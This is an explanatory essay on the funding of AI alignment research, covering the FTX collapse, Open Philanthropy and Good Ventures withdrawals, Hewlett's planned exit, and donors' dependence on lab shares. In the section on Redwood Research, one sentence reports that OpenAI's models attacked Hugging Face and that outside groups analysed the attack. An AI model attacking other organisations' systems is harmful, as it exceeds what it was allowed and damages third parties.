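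Upfront payment protects researchers if a sponsor loses interest, but it protected Future Fund grantees much less when their sponsor went bankrupt. The same would be true if a lab went bankrupt, because bankruptcy law makes no exception for money a company has spent on alignment research. A researcher with a large grant from a young company therefore has reason to consider its finances as well as its priorities.

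### Emergency money and a higher bar

Help came quickly, but the amounts were small. On November 13, Woods, Spartz and Spartz (2022) offered Future Fund grantees bridge funding of less than $10,000 each in *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding*. The application form took under ten minutes. They acknowledged that their budget was small.

Open Philanthropy made the larger offer. It invited applications from grantees who had not received all their money, and from those who had received money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. Applicants had to pass a fresh review, though Open Philanthropy said it would consider the benefits of continuity. It did not offer to insure grantees against clawback. Insurance would have spared many of them two miserable years, but it might have encouraged the estate to sue, because someone with money would have been paying the claims.

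Some of the help was for people leaving their projects. Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 for the career transition plans of individual grantees, a figure that excludes its rescue grants to organizations. The work also took up scarce staff time. Ajeya Cotra recalls in *New roles on my team* (2023) that she started making grants at Open Philanthropy that October and was soon handling the FTX rescue full time. She returned to a more normal programme in late January.

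Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of Open Philanthropy, announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that the funder was pausing most new commitments in its longtermist programmes, which aim to protect humanity's long-term future and include AI safety. It would still honour existing commitments and make some urgent grants. The pause lasted until around the end of December.

Open Philanthropy's standards stayed higher after that. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes how staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months and worked out which they could still afford. About 40% of the money had gone to grants that would clearly qualify again, and another 30% to grants that would qualify under certain conditions. Karnofsky's best single estimate of the share that would qualify was 55%. He added that the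 rest had not been bad grants.

The FTX collapse was only one reason for the change. Meta's share price had also fallen, which reduced the wealth of Open Philanthropy's main donors, and there were more good projects to fund. An alignment group that Bankman-Fried had never funded could therefore lose its next grant partly because of FTX's collapse. A second philanthropic funder protects a group well against a mistake or a change of priorities at the first, but much less well when it also has to support the other groups that lost their funding.

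Karnofsky nevertheless expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, and his reasoning shows why a large endowment can be steadier than a company's annual budget. Open Philanthropy chose a spending rate that its capital could support for 20 to 50 years. With investment returns of 5% a year after inflation, a fund of $1 billion can pay out about $80 million a year for 20 years, or $55 million a year for 50. No lab has published a comparable plan for its outside grants. But Open Philanthropy's plan steadies only its total spending, so a grantee it ranks near the bottom can lose all its funding even in a year when the total rises.

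### Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024

Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. In 2024, it was the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, which recommended grants to it. That year, it announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and would no longer expand into new causes by default. The exits affected less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area.

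Good Ventures said it had already notified the grantees immediately affected. It apologized to them and said the decision was no reflection on the value of their work. Open Philanthropy apologized too, for not anticipating the change better. It is unclear how long the grantees had to prepare, but the apology suggests that some were surprised.

Moskovitz and Tuna want to give away nearly all their money in their lifetimes, and Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes Good Ventures as approaching the level of spending this required. Open Philanthropy also turned to advising other donors, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. A spending limit explains why a foundation would stop adding new causes, but not why it dropped these particular ones.

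According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, argues that from about mid-2023 the reputational concerns of Moskovitz and Good Ventures increasingly limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. In his view, a low risk of embarrassment was no longer enough for a grant, and the risk had to be *obviously* low. He blames poor communication between the staff and the donor, which left the staff guessing. Open Philanthropy sent a written response but declined to take part in the recorded discussion.

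Habryka has a stake in this, since Open Philanthropy had been one of Lightcone's two biggest funders. But he describes a plausible way for a donor to narrow research without rejecting a proposal. If grantmakers can't tell what will upset the donor, they will avoid anything that might, and applicants will learn to do the same. Rohner and colleagues found something similar among economists who relied on a government funder, although that government had published its list of unwelcome words.

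Replacement funding can be uneven, as it was for Rethink Priorities, a research organization. Good Ventures had supported much of its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals over the previous 18 months. The Navigation Fund, another philanthropic donor, agreed to sustain the insect welfare work through 2026, but other invertebrate and wild animal projects had no secure funding several months later. Research on whether AI systems could be sentient received some money from other sources, but no long-term commitment.

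By October 2025, Good Ventures had partly changed course again. It was willing to support work on digital minds (the possible consciousness and moral status of AI systems) and to consider a wider range of grants in right-of-center AI policy. This was good news for the field, but it came more than a year after the withdrawal, and a researcher whose contract had ended in the meantime would have needed another job.

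These decisions favoured most alignment researchers. Open Philanthropy (2025) reported that its grants for technical AI safety had grown from $40 million in 2024 to a projected total of over $130 million in 2025. The withdrawals hurt people working on unusual subjects, who would also have struggled to interest a lab.

### A planned exit: Hewlett's Cyber Initiative

The Hewlett Foundation's Cyber Initiative is a much better model of how a funder can leave a field. Hewlett started it in 2014 to build up the study of cyber policy, including encryption, surveillance and internet governance. The programme was temporary from the beginning, and Hewlett renewed it in 2017 and closed it at the end of 2023. Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) puts the total cost at $163.6 million, including 344 grants.

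Hewlett started by giving $15 million each to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. After 2017, it gave think tanks fewer but larger, longer and more flexible grants. As the end approached, it helped grantees learn to raise money elsewhere. Its last big awards, in 2022 and 2023, were $5 million to $6 million each for four institutions that mainly serve minority students, including Spelman College and Florida A&M University.

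The results seem to have depended on the type of institution funded. Informing Change, a consultancy hired by Hewlett, found that the university programmes were well placed to continue. Enrolment had risen, and universities have students and permanent staff to sustain a subject. The consultancy could not tell whether the think tanks had enough money to last. Some interviewees wished the final four grants had come sooner, because those institutions had missed years of introductions and other help that earlier grantees received.

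Ten years of warning was not enough on its own to produce a replacement funder. Hewlett had entered the field almost alone, and some interviewees suspected that its large early grants had discouraged other foundations by making their money seem unnecessary. They believed others would have been more likely to join if Hewlett had approached them as partners near the start. Alignment funders could apply this advice fairly easily by asking a second donor to pay part of a programme's costs from its first year.

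The Hewlett Foundation's *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* predicts more confidently that what the grantees built "will persist and thrive" after the foundation leaves. Informing Change finished its work in October 2023, before the money stopped, so it could only report what people expected. A follow-up study of the think tanks several years later would be far more useful and show how much of the benefit came from the long notice.

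In July 2026, the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced a new $100 million, five-year programme on emerging technology and security, which covers AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. This came about two and a half years after its earlier programme ended, so even an exemplary exit can leave a grantee without a sponsor for longer than most alignment grants last.

### Ordinary grants and ordinary turnover

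A fraud, a billionaire's change of mind and a ten-year wind-down are not typical, so it would be unfair to judge philanthropy by them alone. The best measure would be the share of grantees applying for renewal who receive it. Neither the main philanthropic funders of alignment research nor the labs appear to publish this figure.

Karnofsky's 55% is the nearest substitute, but a poor one. It measures money rather than grantees, covers every longtermist subject, and comes from the months after a crisis. It also describes a hypothetical decision, so the actual renewal rate could have been quite different.

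The evidence about turnover inside the funder is better. Cotra writes that Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety programme had changed leaders and direction several times since 2015. In 2021, the three people who had mainly run it all left for other roles. For a while nobody was in overall charge, and one colleague handled the bigger grants while another handled the smaller ones. By October 2023, Open Philanthropy had closed most of the old programmes, and until that month Cotra had been the only person there working mainly on technical AI safety. She had not had time to open applications or get to know academics who might want to work on safety.

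This closely resembles what happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team, but the funding didn't stop. Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million for technical AI safety in 2022, considerably more than in any of the previous several years. This is probably because a foundation's main business is giving grants, so it has to replace grantmakers who leave, whereas a lab can lose its grantmakers and keep selling models. The departures may still have hurt some grantees, especially academics who had no contact with the new staff.

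An individual organization's income can also vary widely from year to year. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The drop may not reflect a loss of funding, because American charities often record all of a multi-year grant in the year it is promised. Redwood still spent $2.9 million in 2024, so it evidently had reserves. One year's accounts are therefore not enough to judge a group's financial security.

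The essay also recounts how Coordinal Research, a small AI safety project, ended. Its founder described a field with "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient Giving turned down his request for $1 million. He relied on six-month grants, barely longer than OpenAI's fellowship, and the funder did not contact him during that time. He used his own savings to keep going, and the grants simply ran out. The labs also released features similar to his tools, so more money might not have saved the project.

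A researcher turned down by Coefficient Giving can apply elsewhere, but no other funder could replace it for the whole field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the better-known alternatives, recommended roughly $34 million in total for 89 organizations in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. That is about a quarter of what Open Philanthropy expected to spend on technical AI safety alone.

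### Philanthropic sponsors and labs compared

| Sponsor | Notice | Awards already made | Replacement money | Influence on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Superalignment grants) | None before the team closed | Apparently honoured | Some grantees had other funders | Chose the topics, then asked for little |
| FTX Future Fund | None | Unpaid sums frozen, and past payments at risk | Emergency grants after a new review | Let outsiders choose most AI projects |
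| Good Ventures (2024) | Told grantees before the public | Unclear | Partial and mostly short-term | Dropped some topics, then reconsidered |
| Hewlett Foundation | Years | Completed, with large closing grants | Uncertain for think tanks | Gave grantees flexible money |

Existing awards fared both best and worst under philanthropic funders. OpenAI seems to have kept paying its grantees after it lost interest in the team behind the grants, and nobody has reported a lab trying to recover alignment money it had already paid. The Future Fund's grantees did worse because its money vanished, not because its priorities changed. The fund depended on a single young business, and in that respect it was closer to a company programme than to an old foundation like Hewlett.

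Philanthropic funders do better than labs at giving notice, mainly because of Hewlett. A lab could copy Hewlett's approach cheaply. OpenAI, for example, could announce today that its fellowship will run for three more years and finish with a year of closing grants. Companies may be reluctant to commit when their plans change so quickly, but about $10 million is a very small sum for a leading lab, and a fixed end date would help researchers more than vague hopes of renewal.

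Foundation funding gives researchers only somewhat more independence than lab funding. A foundation has less reason than a lab to fear a paper about a dangerous model, and it can't punish the author by withdrawing access. But it can still decline to fund subjects that might embarrass its donor, and in a field with one dominant funder, applicants may have to take its preferences as seriously as they would a lab's. Philanthropic money is probably safer for a researcher who wants to criticize OpenAI, but it may be no better for one whose proposal sounds strange.

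Uptake suffers least when a foundation withdraws, because foundations don't train models. The researcher loses a salary but keeps any contacts at the labs. A foundation may also know surprisingly little about what its money achieved. Cotra wrote that a well-staffed team should, among other things, review the results of its large grants, and admitted that hers was nowhere near that standard. Hewlett did pay for a proper evaluation, but Informing Change still found it hard to trace the grantees' effect on policy because so much of their advice was informal or confidential.

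## How far philanthropic money depends on the labs

Many of the people who fund foundations own shares in AI labs. A researcher who replaces a lab's grant with a philanthropic one may therefore still depend on the AI industry, though less directly. The strength of this link depends on which company made the donor rich and whether the donor has sold the shares.

### From shares to research groups

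Most of Redwood Research's money comes from an older technology company, Facebook, through Dustin Moskovitz, Cari Tuna and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025, over 12 times what Redwood spent in 2024. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face the following July, Redwood was one of the two main outside groups that the company brought in to analyse the attack. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that organizations like this "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

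Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, uses this case to argue that outside scrutiny of the labs is coming to depend on the labs' market value. That argument is premature for Redwood, whose grant came a year before any leading lab sold shares to the public. But even Moskovitz's older fortune is not entirely separate from the industry, because Facebook's parent company, Meta, also develops AI models. He and Tuna were also early investors in Anthropic.

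Future grants could take a much shorter route from a lab to a researcher. An Anthropic employee who was paid partly in shares can donate some to a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that lets people give now and choose the recipients later. Anthropic matches the gift with shares of its own. The account can then pay a research group directly or through an intermediary such as Coefficient. The size of the eventual grant depends on Anthropic's share price until someone sells the shares and invests the money in something else.

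### One large funder

Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, according to Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that over $200 million of that came from donors other than her and Moskovitz. So roughly four-fifths still came from one couple. Coefficient has admitted that it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and has asked other funders to correct its blind spots, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* recounts. (Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder.)

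Open Philanthropy's preferences can affect the whole field. Its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research offered about $40 million over five months. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas and described the list as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". It marked some areas as favourites and warned that it would be hard to persuade on three others, including "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". Researchers with ideas of that kind could still apply, but might reasonably have been discouraged.

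A year later, Resolution, a new nonprofit that combines mathematical theory with experiments to work on aligning superintelligence, announced a grant from Coefficient four times as large, at $160 million. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The grant was not a complete reversal, because the 2025 call had also welcomed some theoretical work. But theorists' prospects improved enormously because of a single funder's decision, which took six weeks from the first conversation.

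Coefficient is Resolution's only funder at the start. Resolution plans to raise larger sums from a mix of sources once it can show that AI systems are speeding up its research. In its launch announcement, Resolution said it wanted 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and had originally hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. An organization that size would struggle to replace its only funder with the grants of a few hundred thousand dollars typical elsewhere in the field.

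The base award also includes a small budget for Resolution to make grants to others. A group funded by both Coefficient and Resolution could eventually lose both grants if Coefficient changed its mind. Several of Resolution's founders came from the UK AISI team that ran the Alignment Project, where they gave out money from governments, companies and charities. They now depend on a single charity. Their departure may help explain why the Alignment Project has no second round, although UK AISI has not said so.

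Resolution considered working inside a lab and decided against it. It expects to look for evidence that alignment is hard as well as for solutions, and explained that "we might need to yell" if it finds only obstacles. Like METR, it can pay salaries from donations without relying on the labs, but it still needs them for access to their newest models. It acknowledges that the labs may refuse access unless it invests heavily in security.

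### Wealth from the AI listings

Berger told Smith in September 2026 that American philanthropy could gain around $40 billion a year if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. He took this from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the listings would create $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give away $37 billion, which is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends but less than a tenth of all American giving.

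Most of the money would go to other causes, such as global health. But if only 1% of $40 billion went to technical AI safety, the field would gain $400 million a year, about three times what Open Philanthropy expected to spend on it in 2025.

Anthropic met its half of the condition on November 19. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price. In March, Transformer had valued the same pledge at $37.8 billion, using the company's valuation at the time and an estimate of the founders' holdings. The estimates aren't exactly comparable, but the difference suggests how quickly charitable wealth can grow on paper.

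This money can also shrink quickly. Pollard reports that sceptics doubt how much there will be to give away, given high borrowing costs and turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia. If Anthropic's shares fell by a third before the founders sold any, their pledge would be worth about $37 billion less. Research groups therefore can't sensibly hire people on the basis of the pledge's current value.

Little of this money is available yet. Pollard reports that many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. But many have an unusually strong incentive to give. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that about half of the staff take part in the company's donation matching, and that Anthropic matched early employees' gifts at three to one. At that rate, a gift of $1 million in shares would become $4 million, all of it in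 Anthropic stock until the charity sells.

Donors may also take years to decide. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Even willing donors need organizations to fund, and Resolution says alignment research is short of experienced people who could start new ones. It admits that its own hiring may make the shortage worse.

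More donors could still help researchers whom Coefficient has turned down. Thousands of employees will have different tastes, and someone may like a project that every professional grantmaker finds strange. Berger described Anthropic's donors as a "bunch of individuals" and doesn't expect Coefficient to be overwhelmingly dominant. But busy people often let an expert decide. Coefficient invites donors with over $250,000 a year to join its funds, and if most of the new donors accept, the number of people making funding decisions will stay about the same even though many more people contribute.

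Anthropic is also setting up its own fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to it, subject to stockholder approval. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. If that baseline were $1.5 trillion, a rise to $2.25 trillion could more than double the fund, from $75 billion to about $158 billion. The fund's spending power could therefore be even more sensitive to Anthropic's value than an ordinary shareholder's wealth is.

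Alignment researchers may not benefit from Anthropic's new fund. Anthropic says its safety research will stay inside the company, and the example it gives of what the fund might do is to help workers affected by AI. The fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so a grant from it would be closer to lab sponsorship than to independent philanthropy.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation depends more completely on one lab than any other large charity does. Its main asset is a 26% stake in OpenAI, which Olson values at about $130 billion. It also appoints OpenAI's board, so it has power over the company as well as an interest in its success.

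The OpenAI Foundation's home page lists "AI Resilience" as one of three initial programmes, covering practical technical ways to reduce AI's risks and increase its benefits. In September, the foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, was joining its board. His appointment is encouraging for people who want the foundation to take alignment seriously, but it's hard to find a public total for what it has given to alignment research.

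The grants that the OpenAI Foundation has described in detail went to causes other than alignment research. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million for 208 community organizations and $9.5 million for groups working mainly on health and local journalism. The foundation promised another $50 million for the fund in 2026. These grants were part of a plan to spend at least $1 billion over a year on medicine, jobs, AI resilience and other programmes, but the foundation has not published how the money is divided among them.

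A billion dollars is under 1% of the foundation's stake in OpenAI. If it spent 10% of the stake a year, as in Ransohoff's model, it would give away $13 billion annually. It may have good reasons to increase its giving slowly, since it is still hiring and would have to sell OpenAI shares or borrow against them to spend much more. For now, the foundation is a possible sponsor, but alignment researchers shouldn't count on it to replace any other.

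If the foundation becomes a major sponsor, its control of OpenAI could help get the research it funds used. If the company ignored a useful safety method the foundation had funded, the foundation could ask why, with an authority Coefficient lacks. But its grantees would have trouble staying independent, because a finding that led the world to restrict OpenAI's models could reduce the value of nearly everything the foundation owns.

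### Whether lab wealth discourages criticism

The same worry applies to Anthropic's founders and staff. Suppose a research group concludes that nobody should train a more powerful model until some problem is solved, and investors cut Anthropic's valuation by 10% in response. At the offer price, the founders' pledge would be worth about $11 billion less. Even without a threat from the founders, the group's managers might soften the recommendation, or donors might prefer groups that never make one.

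Transformer expects groups that run evaluations, do alignment research or design workable rules to benefit most from Anthropic money. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, is unlikely to get much. Holly Elmore, who runs its American branch, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests". That charge is serious but hard to test. Coefficient's donors had a tie to Anthropic, but Coefficient could also have refused because it thought the campaign was ineffective.

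The conflict is also much smaller for some kinds of research. A better method of detecting deception would probably make Anthropic's models more valuable, so its shareholders have good reason to pay for it. They have less reason to pay for a proof that the company's whole approach will fail, so the conflict would affect Resolution more than a group that improves existing tests.

The example critics cite most often is Holden Karnofsky, who had overseen grants at Open Philanthropy and was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), he explained that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for the foreign-policy think tank. He no longer had much to do with grants, but he wanted to remove any doubt about his role in funding decisions, though he planned to stay on the board for the time being.

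He joined Anthropic in January 2025. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) cites a company spokesperson who confirmed this and said he was working on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of more powerful models. He did not go straight from awarding grants to working for a lab, but the personal connection existed while he was still at Open Philanthropy, and he said openly that his conflict of interest "isn't going away".

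When a reader asked whether he would reduce it, Karnofsky replied that his wife had no current plan to sell all her shares. He said that the shares carry important voting rights, and that even if she sold them all, he could not claim to be impartial about a company she ran. He also said that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, and that the policies he favoured would mostly lower the value of the shares. Even readers who believe him may want somebody else to make the decisions.

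Joe Carlsmith, who had researched AI risk at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he acknowledged that owning shares can make someone less inclined to push for things that would harm the company commercially. He also took seriously the concern that having so many safety researchers at one company could make people less willing to criticize it. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about other AI topics if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself.

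These moves show that funders, researchers and lab staff belong to a small community, where an applicant's harshest paper may be about a grantmaker's former colleague. They are not evidence that any grantee changed a conclusion.

### What the replies establish

Some people doubted that Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees publicly criticized AI companies. One of its employees replied online with about 30 examples that a colleague had collected, mostly social media posts from 2024. They included a critique of Anthropic's research on the inner workings of its models. Several grantees had also helped grade the companies on safety or had signed an open letter defending employees' right to warn the public. A reader questioned two of the names, one of them a journalist at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. The colleague rechecked and found that the list included two Future Perfect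 journalists by mistake, because Open Philanthropy had not funded Future Perfect.

Even without the journalists, the list disproves the strongest version of the complaint, that nobody who takes this money dares to criticize the labs. It can't show how common such criticism is, because the colleague looked for examples and did not count the grantees who stayed silent. It also doesn't show whether people went easier on Anthropic than on OpenAI, or whether any critic later lost a grant. The list was made before Anthropic's staff could give away very much money.

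A better test would start with a random sample of grantees. Researchers could record which companies each grantee criticized and whether the grantee asked for binding limits or only for better safety practices, then compare the results with those for similar people who had other funders. By repeating the study in a few years, they could see whether criticism of Anthropic became rarer among grantees that had accepted its employees' money.

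Funders also have rules for individual conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving says that many of its staff have close personal ties to organizations that benefit from its grants, and that its policy is meant to handle these ties openly and fairly. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* covers personal investments as well as grants. Under its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, whoever approves a grant considers the investigator's relationships first. But since August 2017 Open Philanthropy has generally not published these relationships, partly to protect people's privacy, so outsiders have had to trust that the process works.

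Some foundations make staff with a conflict of interest withdraw from the decision. One forum commenter wrote, while Karnofsky was still in charge of Open Philanthropy, that it did not. The rules may have changed since. Recusal works best when one person has a conflict and a colleague without it can take over. It is much less useful if most of a fund's donors hold shares in the same company.

Moskovitz and Tuna have gone further than recusal. Pollard reports that they transferred their Anthropic stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it. This removes the most obvious objection to their funding Anthropic's critics. If the nonprofit kept the shares, though, the amount it can give away still depends on Anthropic's value. Selling the shares would deal with both problems, but a donor who sold everything in early 2025 would have far less to give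 today. Mathews and Goldman put Anthropic's value at $60 billion then, and it has since listed at $1.5 trillion.

Recipients can set rules too. METR's refusal of money from lab employees is unusually strict. Epoch AI accepts money from labs, and Transformer found no published policy on donations from lab employees at three other AI safety nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI. Under Anthropic's revised policy, outside reviewers of its safety claims should have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the revision, has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the groups that might review those claims. A group that wants to stay eligible as a reviewer may have to turn down such donations long before anyone asks it for a review.

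### A fall in AI share prices

Researchers often combine lab grants with philanthropic ones to protect themselves against losing funding, which works as long as the two don't fall together. If AI companies lost half their market value, for example, a sponsoring lab might halve its outside grants, and donors who still held lab shares might halve their giving. Donors who had already sold their shares and invested across the wider economy might lose 10% of their money.

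| Source of income | Before the fall | After, if donors still hold lab shares | After, if donors have diversified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab grant | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Philanthropic fund | $2 million | $1 million | $1.8 million |
| Government grant | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Total | $4 million | $2.5 million | $3.3 million |

The group loses 38% of its income in one case and 18% in the other, although it has the same three funders in both. Real losses would probably be spread less evenly across groups, because a fund with half as much money tends to keep its favourite projects and drop the rest. Some groups would lose nothing, and others would lose the full $2 million. The groups that lost funding would then look for help at the same time as everyone else, much as groups did after FTX collapsed.

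The lab's part of this is the least certain. Outside grants cost a leading lab very little, and one that has just raised billions of dollars could easily keep paying them through a bad year. It might also cut them when its shares are doing well, since OpenAI's Superalignment programme ended for reasons unrelated to the stock market. Philanthropy still protects researchers fairly well against that kind of change at a single lab, but much less well against a slump across the industry.

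Donors still have some reason to keep AI shares. If AI advances faster than expected, the shares will probably rise, giving donors more to spend just when safety research is most urgent. But share prices can fall while AI progress continues, and researchers need their salaries either way. A donor could sell enough shares to cover a whole grant before promising it, and keep some others for future opportunities. Many of Anthropic's staff will not be able to sell most of their shares until the spring of 2027.
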